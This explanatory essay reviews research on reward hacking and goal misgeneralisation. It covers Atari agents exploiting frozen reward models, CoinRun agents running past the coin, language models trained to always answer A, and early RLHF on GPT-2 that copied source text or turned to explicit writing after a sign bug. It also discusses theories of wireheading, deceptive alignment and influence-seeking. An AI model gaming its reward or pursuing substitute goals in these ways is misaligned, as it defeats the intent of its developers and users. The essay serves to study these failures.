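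The evidence that online feedback works also rests mainly on synthetic labels, which a program produces from the game's score. A reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues was most concerned about this reliance, because human feedback seemed nearly always to do worse, and worried that the program was just helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. Human raters can be fooled by a camera angle or favor directions they think are promising, but a program that reads the score does neither. The evidence is therefore strongest for a rater that would not exist in any task where people need a learned reward.

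### Later tests of frozen rewards

Nobody followed up the half-page experiment in any depth for several years. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues then repeated it in simpler settings, again with synthetic labels, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They learned a reward online, froze it, and trained new, randomly initialized agents on it.

One setting was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers varied how much training the original agent got between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. More training made the original agent better and the new agents worse. A well-trained agent soon runs well in nearly every clip, so the comparisons mostly cover good running and give little information about how to get from flailing to running. The researchers suggest that the reward model then gives poor guidance to a beginner. If so, a frozen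 reward can fail because it is uninformative where the new agent starts, even if it contains no loophole for the agent to exploit.

Their other setting, two rooms joined by a doorway, did contain false rewards. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave parts of it a high reward by accident. The original agent rarely visited those parts, but new agents, which the researchers computed as near-optimal for the whole learned reward, went to them, and some ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, eliminated the problem because the models' accidental errors partly cancelled out.

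Christiano and colleagues had averaged three reward models, while Ibarz and colleagues used only one, because using several had slowed training without improving it. Averaging several models might have made their frozen rewards harder to exploit. However, McKinney and colleagues warn that fixes found in small experiments may not carry over to larger ones, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

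The early experiments support the claim that an agent is likely to find and exploit a learned reward's errors if the reward stays fixed and the agent explores widely and optimises hard against it. Both Atari papers directly support the first condition, that the reward stays fixed. The role of wide exploration is more of an inference from cases like the two rooms, because neither paper tested an agent that had to stay close to behaviour the raters had already judged. Even when all the conditions held, the game score did not collapse in every game.

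Training for longer on a reward can also make a policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards, starting from different random seeds, performed nearly as well as possible in all three tasks. But the glucose policy's performance deteriorated when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting its reward.

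## What did the Procgen experiments show, and when?

The CoinRun agent that runs past its coin has become a standard example of an AI system learning the wrong goal. CoinRun dates from December 2018 and the Procgen suite from December 2019, but the results from moving the coin appeared in 2021, so they can't have shaped what people expected before 2020.

### A benchmark for overfitting

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent must see before it can play new ones. The agent starts at the far left, and its only reward is for touching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on those they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable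 at 16,000.

The test levels came from the same generator, so the coin was at the far right in those too. An agent that had learned to get the coin would have scored the same as one that had learned to go right, and the experiment wasn't meant to tell them apart.

A year later, OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) presented Procgen as a direct measure of how quickly an agent learns skills that generalise. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones, and that larger networks generalised better. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as researchers did with Atari games. These agents seemed to make progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. The lesson in 2019 was that agents trained from scratch memorise, which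 is a worry about their competence rather than about which goal they pursue.

### The argument from 2019

The result with the moved coin seemed to confirm an earlier argument. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that search through possible actions or plans for the one that scores best on an objective represented inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Training selects a network for what it does on the training data, and programmers cannot set the mesa-objective directly, so it can differ from the objective used in training.

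In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might navigate competently to the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect training to produce the wrong objective. If the training data fit many objectives, the unintended ones outnumber the intended one. Some of the unintended ones will also be simpler, and training tends to favour simple solutions. A substitute objective can also save computation. For example, a child who dislikes pain needn't work out how a stubbed toe would affect its chances of reproducing. They also raised a more alarming possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other objective.

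The point about numbers is weak unless we know how likely training is to find each objective. The point about simplicity depends on what the network starts with. For a network with random weights, "red" is probably much easier to learn than "door", but the difference could be small for one that already represents doors. The researchers offered no experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. They wrote that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

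### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues took their main inspiration for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) from this argument. They trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies on their way to the end of the level, but generally touched the coin only by accident. The 2022 version of the paper added experiments and adopted the name "goal misgeneralization".

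The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. The more often they did this, the less often the agent ran past the coin in the test, and even 2% made a large difference.

A later replication gives a better idea of how often the agent missed the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. This sounds respectable, but a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. (These figures are not comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who scored their agents differently.)

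Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different learning algorithm. When they made the coin invisible, their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had only ever bumped into coins on its way right. When they trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was. The problem was therefore easy to fix in CoinRun, provided that the designer knew which feature to vary.

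### Cheese, gems and keys

In another game that Koch and colleagues adapted, the agent had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In a third game, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

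The third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had the reverse. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

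The training data in this game contained evidence against valuing keys, because picking one up never earned any reward. But keys were scarce and each one could open a chest, so an agent that overvalued them still did well. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a gridworld where apples earn reward and shields protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

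Researchers mostly built these settings to produce the failure. Matthew Barnett had proposed keys and chests in 2019 to illustrate the argument about learned objectives, and Hubinger had suggested the maze. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples were also deliberate, so they are weak evidence of how likely the problem is in practice. One exception, in which nobody had designed the training to cause the failure, is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that knew the order. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

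### Did the CoinRun agent have a goal?

The 2022 experiments by Koch and colleagues suggest that "goal" may be too strong a word. Their agent's network had two outputs, an actor that chose the next move and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was still highest just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall.

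The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The rule "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" describes the actor's behavior at least as well as a goal of reaching the end does, and following that rule requires no internal search. The researchers say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The results support the 2019 argument's claim about ambiguous training data, but not its claims about internal objectives or deception.

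### A correct reward and ambiguous data

An agent that runs past the coin gives up the reward, so it is not reward hacking. Human feedback on the training levels would not have removed the ambiguity, since raters would have approved of the same runs that earned the reward. They could have corrected the agent only after seeing a level with the coin somewhere else.

A learned reward can suffer from the same ambiguity, and then the distinction gets harder to maintain. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns a traveller's preferences from her bookings. Her true score for a flight is −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant instead learns +1, −5 and +2, as if she liked expensive night flights. Here is how the two sets of weights score one of her past choices:

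| Flight | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

Both rank the first flight highest, which is the one she booked. But given several non-stop flights, the assistant would favour the expensive night ones. A policy trained against this learned reward would get a high predicted score for choices she dislikes, so misgeneralisation in a reward model can lead to reward hacking, as defined earlier. The CoinRun critic made a similar error when it assigned a high value to the end of the level with or without a coin.

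Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. If the labellers preferred harmful but informative answers, the model learned what they taught it, and the fault lay in the feedback.

### What could have favoured the coin?

Because nothing in training distinguished getting the coin from going right, the outcome depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go right because it is such a simple pattern of actions. To pursue the coin, the agent would also have had to pick it out from the other pixels and connect it with the reward.

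People know that coins are usually worth collecting, so they would see the coin as a plausible goal. But in many platform games, coins are extras and the real aim is to reach the end of the level, so a person might well run past the first coin too. Unlike the agent, though, a person who reached the wall and got nothing would probably go back.

Language models have this kind of knowledge but can still fail. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" The example involved no reinforcement learning, and pretraining teaches models to continue patterns, so it is better evidence about imitation than about rewards.

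In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much closer to CoinRun. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions, with a checkable reward for choosing the right option, which was always A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled, where always choosing A would score about 25%. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training. Size alone doesn't explain which models were affected, since Llama 3.1-8B is bigger than some of the models that kept most of their accuracy.

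Some models calculated the correct number but still answered A. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 19% of questions according to an automatic check of the final number, or 66% according to a language model judge, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options only partly corrected it, and two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still answered A on about 84% of a small set of unrelated questions.

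Unlike the CoinRun agent, many of these models could already do the intended task after pretraining, yet training on a correct but ambiguous reward still displaced that behaviour in several of them. The design may have exaggerated this effect, because the models had to answer with a letter alone in the first stage of training. A small model that can't solve the problem without writing out its working would earn little reward from any strategy except choosing A.

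*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly well beyond that task. The resemblance is fairly loose, because the narrow task often consists of harmful advice or reward hacking, whereas every rewarded answer or action in CoinRun and the maths experiment was correct.

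### Remedies

Adding varied training data works when designers can anticipate what will change. Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without new reward information. Their algorithm compared images from the old and new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The result is encouraging but hard to assess, because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it works.

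*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible. Standard training maximises the average return, so an agent can neglect a rare kind of level with little effect on that average. Under minimax training, even a few levels with a moved coin would strongly affect training, because an agent that runs past the coin has high regret there. The method reduced goal misgeneralisation in experiments, but current versions do not prevent it in every case. It also needs levels with the coin in different places, which the original CoinRun generator did not provide.

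## What did researchers predict before 2020, and on what grounds?

The boat race and the Atari reward models came early enough to affect forecasts made in the 2010s, and researchers cited them. But before either experiment, people were already arguing that machines would game their rewards, and the most pessimistic forecasts didn't use evidence from game-playing agents.

### Wireheading before the boat race

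The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the most influential early book on the dangers of advanced AI, that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to give a machine good values. His reason was wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. He thought an agent trained to maximise future reward would probably do this once it understood the world well enough to see that it could.

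Bostrom explained the training method using a program that learns backgammon by gradually improving its estimates of how good each position is. The program hadn't cheated, and his argument didn't depend on any program cheating. Elsewhere in the book he used thought experiments about machines that satisfy their goals too literally, such as one that aims to make people smile and does so by paralysing their faces into permanent grins.

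Theorists had been discussing wireheading for about a decade by then. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, who called wireheading "self-delusion". Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs at once, but theorists could prove things about it. We should expect an ideal agent to tamper with its reward signal if it can get more reward that way than by doing its task.

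### Warnings and remedies in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied the worry about reward hacking to more ordinary machines, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. The researchers expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex. They cited theoretical work and learning agents that had exploited glitches in video games.

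*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also warned that a reward function learned over many dimensions might give absurdly high values for some inputs. One defence it considered was to train the reward function in advance and keep it fixed, so that the agent couldn't influence it. It noted that a fixed reward function couldn't learn from later feedback, which might create other weaknesses. Two years later, agents trained on Atari games with frozen reward models learned to exploit the models' errors.

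In OpenAI's post on the boat race, Clark and Amodei concluded that imperfect measures often work well but sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggested that an agent could learn by imitating people, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course. Or it could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, because a typical racing game is about finishing the race.

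This last suggestion resembles what pretraining later did for language models, except that the common sense would have come from other games. Clark and Amodei thought it could go wrong. An agent used to racing games where driving off the road has minor consequences might assume the same in a setting with much higher stakes. And if a neural network supplied the reward, it might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that matched no reasonable goal. They based this second warning on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong output. The second warning was a good forecast of what happened in Atari, but the boat race wasn't the evidence for it, because the boat's reward was not a neural network.

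### A theorem about corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues used the boat race as the first example in a theoretical paper. They grouped it with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and an agent that misinterprets the person it is learning from. In each case, the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward. They asked how well an agent could do under these conditions.

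In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, though it may leave the reward unchanged in most states. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about the environment.

If the researchers placed no limits on what corruption could look like, every policy had at least half of the worst possible regret. The robot in the shower, for example, observes a very high reward that might be false. If it leaves to bake a cake, the reward for the cake might also be false, and it cannot tell from its observations whether either reward is true.

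Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier. The agent could reach every state and stay wherever it liked, only a limited number of states were corrupt, and high true rewards were common. Even so, they proved that there are sets of possible environments in which an agent's average regret per step approaches

1 − 1/|S|

where |S| is the number of states. With ten states this is 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The agent explores, finds the state with the highest observed reward and stays there, and in the worst case that state is corrupt and worth nothing. An agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward does just as badly, because it has no data that would reveal which states are corrupt.

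The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that such environments exist, but not that they are common or that a reward model fitted to human judgments would resemble one. It also assumes that the agent has no other information about which rewards to trust, which fairly describes an agent trained from scratch.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could show the reward is false. The researchers then compared methods that let an agent learn about a state without being in it, and judged two the safest. In one, a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of a situation. In the other, the agent learns human values from stories, including news reports, fairy tales and novels. Language models trained on feedback now learn from both human evaluations and human writing.

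They also considered making the agent optimise less hard. A quantiliser chooses at random among the states that look good instead of taking the best-looking one. Suppose that 2 out of 100 states are corrupt: they look perfect but are worth nothing. The other 98 have accurate rewards, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that goes to the best-looking state gets nothing. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 20 will land on an honest state 18 times out of 20, and those 18 are worth about 0.9 on average, so it can expect

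18/20 × 0.9 ≈ 0.8

This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Forecasts after the Atari experiments

By 2018, researchers could study real learned rewards. Jan Leike of DeepMind, lead author on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, discussed his work on them in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*.

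Leike described how an agent had exploited its reward model in Hero, one of the three Atari games where the score collapsed when the reward model was frozen. The player gets points for shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot went the other way. The reward model predicted the shot was about to hit and gave a high reward. The spider survived, so the agent could keep repeating this. Leike said online feedback gets around this problem.

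Leike was less certain about tasks that are too complex for people to judge. He proposed handling these with recursive reward modelling, in which people train helper agents to assist with the evaluation. If an agent designed a computer chip that no one could fully understand, one helper might evaluate the chip's speed and another its thermal properties. People would make some mistakes in training the helpers, and the helpers' resulting mistakes would affect the main agent's reward. Leike said his team hadn't done much work on how such errors accumulate.

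Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences, published a much more pessimistic essay, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. He expected machine learning to make society better at pursuing what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people really want, such as less crime. He also worried that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves, though he did not claim to know how often this would happen. His case, like the 2019 argument about learned objectives, rested on general reasoning and social examples.

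The table sets out what each work predicted, under what conditions, and what evidence it used.

| Work | Prediction | Condition | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | The agent takes over its reward signal | It understands the world well enough | Theory |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Reward hacking becomes more common | Agents and environments get more complex | Theory and existing systems, including game agents |
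| OpenAI, 2016 | A learned reward has false regions of high reward | A neural network extrapolates the reward to a new task | Adversarial examples |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2017 | The agent gets almost no true reward | Worst case, with no way to identify corrupt rewards | Theorems, with the boat race as an illustration |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017 | The agent games a slightly wrong learned reward | People have given too little feedback | Argument; the experiments used hand-written rewards |
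| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018 | Developers can avoid reward gaming in practice | Feedback is online | Atari agents |
| *What failure looks like*, 2019 | Measurable goals displace real ones, and some systems seek influence | Machine learning becomes much more powerful | General argument |
| Future of Life Institute, 2019 | Agents find loopholes in a learned reward | Feedback is not online | Atari agents |

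The two most pessimistic forecasts, Bostrom's and Christiano's, did not rely on game-playing agents. In the two that relied most on Atari, researchers concluded that feedback training could work if people kept giving feedback.

### Did game-playing agents cause the pessimism?

The best evidence that game-playing agents shaped early expectations of training on human feedback comes from Jan Leike's later recollections. In a December 2022 post, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he wrote that a few years earlier the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) had seemed to run through agents trained from scratch in a wide range of games. These agents would have learned to survive or win, but wouldn't have known much about human values. Leike repeated this in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He gave the example of Universe, the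 software OpenAI was using to train agents on games when it reported the CoastRunners result.

These recollections concern what Leike thought advanced AI would be like, and don't suggest that seeing agents exploit loopholes made him pessimistic. An AGI trained on games would have been hard to align even if earlier agents had never exploited a loophole, because it would have had little idea of what people care about. From-scratch agents may therefore have contributed to pessimism mainly as a picture of future AI, and less through the loopholes they found.

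Leike was also looking back from OpenAI, after training language models on human feedback had gone much better than he had hoped. He sounded less definite in 2019, when he told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't think anyone knew whether deep reinforcement learning would scale up to AGI, and that safety researchers should plan for the possibility that it would.

The success of these systems persuaded him to work on them. He had written his PhD on AIXI under Hutter, and he moved to experiments after seeing deep networks learn Atari games and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, defeat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He liked to compare the circling boat with AlphaGo's Move 37 in that match. No human would have done either, but Move 37 helped win the game. He hoped that learned rewards would stop the circling and still allow moves like AlphaGo's, which an agent that only imitated people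 would never find.

Other researchers wanted to work on language early on. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that he first wrote about the approach in 2015, before the boat race. He worried then that people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action, and that a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with a language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He still intended to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, also considered language models the most important area to study, and his team completed its first feedback project with them in 2019.

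Leike pointed out this difference between the groups in his 2019 interview, saying that discussion at OpenAI and at Ought, a research non-profit, centred on answering questions and fine-tuning language models. He preferred to focus on agents because he expected people to build systems that take actions in the world. Both groups seem to have been partly right, since language models increasingly work as agents.

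The experimenters also do not seem to have concluded that human feedback would fail. Clark and Amodei recommended it as a remedy for the boat race problem, the gridworld researchers thought it might solve the specification problem, and the Atari researchers asked for more of it. Some readers probably took the circling boat as a sign that any reward would go wrong, because the example is so memorable. But the pessimistic argument was older than the boat example, and writers in this period mostly used the boat to illustrate it.

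### The forecast that feedback would cost too much

Christiano recalls that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many of those working on alignment, wrongly thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties that might arise if the method worked.

The 2017 reward models needed only about five hours of human work per game. Researchers' doubts about training on human feedback were still understandable, since nobody would pay people to watch hundreds of hours of play for every game.

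Even the people running the project weren't confident. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he had thought at the start that they would more likely than not fail to get it to work as well as they did in the time they had. Christiano had considered using only synthetic labels, which would have shown that the method could learn from a practical number of judgments. Dario Amodei, his manager, convinced him that results with real people would be more compelling.

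Christiano is recalling private conversations, so we can't check how widespread this view was. If it was common, some of the early pessimism about feedback training had nothing to do with reward hacking, and experiments with game-playing agents helped dispel that pessimism. The mistake may also have affected what researchers worked on. Christiano thinks much early alignment research would be necessary only if feedback training needed a prohibitive amount of data.

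### The 2024 dispute about what reward does

In March 2024, the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticized Bostrom's forecast in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Turner called Bostrom's passage on wireheading "nonsense". He argued that Bostrom had misunderstood reinforcement learning, because training with a reward does not usually create a system that seeks reward.

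His argument starts from how training changes a network's weights. In REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that is the ancestor of many current methods, the update after an action is

change in weights = α × R × (direction that makes the action more probable)

where α is a small number called the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. Suppose a policy chooses between two moves with equal probability, α is 0.1, and the only weights are one score for each move. After a reward of 2, the update raises the probability of the chosen move from 0.50 to about 0.55. After a reward of 10, it raises it to about 0.73. The reward determines the size of the change, but the policy never receives it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or want it. (Modern versions mostly use the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected, in place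 of the raw reward. Turner acknowledges this in a footnote.)

Turner therefore objected to using the boat race as evidence for wireheading. The boat went in circles because training had directly reinforced circling. People who worry about wireheading imagine a future AI that decides to pursue its reward signal even though training never reinforced it for doing so. That would be misgeneralisation, and the boat race provides little evidence about how likely it is.

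This seems right about the boat, but a policy can exploit reward without wanting it. The Hero agent's updates reinforced turning away from spiders, just as Turner describes, because the reward model was wrong about where the shot would go. His point weakens Bostrom's argument for wireheading but doesn't affect the prediction that agents will find errors in a learned reward.

Several people objected in the comments on Turner's post. Beren Millidge agreed that many common algorithms do not directly maximise reward, and instead learn rules of thumb that tend to earn it. But he pointed out that other systems do search for high reward when choosing an action. AlphaGo, for example, explores possible sequences of moves before it plays. Millidge expected AI to move towards such systems and thought they posed most of the danger.

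In reply, Turner said that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself, still played extremely well with its search turned off. He would call a system reward-driven only if most of its optimisation came from the search. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered that a large enough search reaches the end of the game, where the true reward corrects any errors in the network's estimates. Their disagreement was partly about words, but it also raised the factual question of how much of a system's ability comes from planning rather than learned habits. In Go, the answer makes little difference to safety, because winning is exactly what the designers wanted to reward.

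Another commenter noted that Bostrom's book describes algorithms that learn to estimate the value of a position, as in the backgammon example, and not algorithms like REINFORCE. Lawrence Chan, a PhD student in the field from 2017, said that researchers already knew Turner's account of the updates, but agreed that they had often confused what training optimises a policy for with what the policy itself tries to do. He thought one reason was that the most impressive systems of the mid-2010s were the Atari network and AlphaGo, which did choose actions by looking for the highest value according to a learned estimate. If he was right, the design of the successful game-playing agents influenced the theorists.

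Irving defended the usual description of reinforcement learning as trying to increase reward. He had proposed debate, a training method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, and described it as an attempt to write down a less hackable reward. He thought that an agent optimised for reward by training differed from one motivated by reward only in capability, because a sufficiently strong agent would do better by learning to pursue reward in new situations.

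Turner had also argued that the opposite of Bostrom's prediction had happened, since reinforcement learning from human feedback became one of the best tools for aligning AI. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, rejected this in a later comment. She wrote that researchers had always expected reinforcement learning to be useful for systems weaker than people, while Bostrom was concerned with stronger ones that keep learning and plan for the long term. She added that developers had already moved beyond the kind of training Turner had in mind and now used reinforcement learning on models' written reasoning. Kosoy is right that Bostrom's forecast was conditional. The success of feedback training with GPT-4 shows that the method was more useful than his readers might have expected, but it doesn't show what would happen with a much more capable agent.

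Kosoy also wasn't reassured that training might fail to produce a reward-maximiser, since the result could be a system with some other bad goal. Steven Byrnes partly disagreed. He suggested that an agent might foresee that tampering with its reward would change its goals, and avoid it for the same reason many people avoid addictive drugs. Kosoy replied that this would rule out one failure without making the desired outcome any more likely, just as a fault in a rocket aimed at the Moon wouldn't make it land on Mars.

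Turner's claim was narrower than his title. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, and mainly disputed that pretraining plus light feedback training would produce a model that schemes against its developers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked about a model with extensive internal reasoning, trained for a very long time on task outcomes in many environments. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would necessarily end in disaster.

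## What happened when feedback training moved to language models?

Several of the people who first applied feedback training to pretrained language models had also run the Atari experiments, where some agents' scores collapsed when they were trained against frozen reward models. They therefore had reason to expect similar trouble with language models. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI published four studies that together test fairly well whether this happened. Their models are small and old by current standards, but later work on larger models has mostly found the same pattern.

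### Summaries that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and the other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The reward model started from the same pretrained network as the policy, because judging text takes some knowledge of language.

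The style tasks were easy. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. All of those comparisons used the original model's output. Collecting labels throughout training instead made almost no difference, and labellers split 50–50 between the two trained versions on happy text and 52–48 on descriptive text. Atari agents, by contrast, had done poorly when they got all their labels at the start.

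Summarising went less well. With 60,000 labels and online feedback, the models mostly learned to copy. They reproduced whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though they skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text slightly better than the models' summaries.

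Copied sentences are usually true, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries from each task, they judged 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 for the original model on each task. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied text so far above what people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because it was a quick way to get through the work.

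Online feedback couldn't correct this because the labellers approved of it, much as the contractors in Pong had approved of clean hits. It may even have made things worse, since labels had to arrive quickly during training and the researchers often noticed a drop in their quality only after the run had finished. Labellers still preferred the online model's summaries to those of a model trained with frozen feedback, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news, and the frozen version often got facts wrong. Part of this gap may be noise, because training runs varied a lot and the researchers could not afford to repeat them. As a compromise for future work, they proposed collecting a batch of labels, freezing the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting another batch.

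### The KL penalty and a sign error

Ziegler and colleagues also charged the policy for moving away from the original language model. The reward for an output was

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to that output, and β sets the size of the charge. The average of the log ratio over the trained model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For happy continuations the researchers aimed for a KL divergence of 10, which means that a typical output is about e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the original. That sounds enormous, but these continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so it comes to a factor of about 1.5 per token.

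Without the penalty, the model produced strings of exclamation marks and repeated words such as "easily" and "instantly". The reward in this test came from a network trained to recognise positive product reviews, which evidently scored such text highly. This was the study's closest parallel to the Atari collapses, but it is not very surprising, because the reward measured only how positive the text was and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent.

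A code change also accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers would rate worst. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

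This is only an anecdote, but it shows a failure that the Atari agents could hardly have had. An agent that exploited a bad reward in Hero or Montezuma's Revenge also stopped playing the game well, so the problem was easy to see in the score. But the language model stayed fluent while producing the opposite of what people wanted.

### A rise and then a fall

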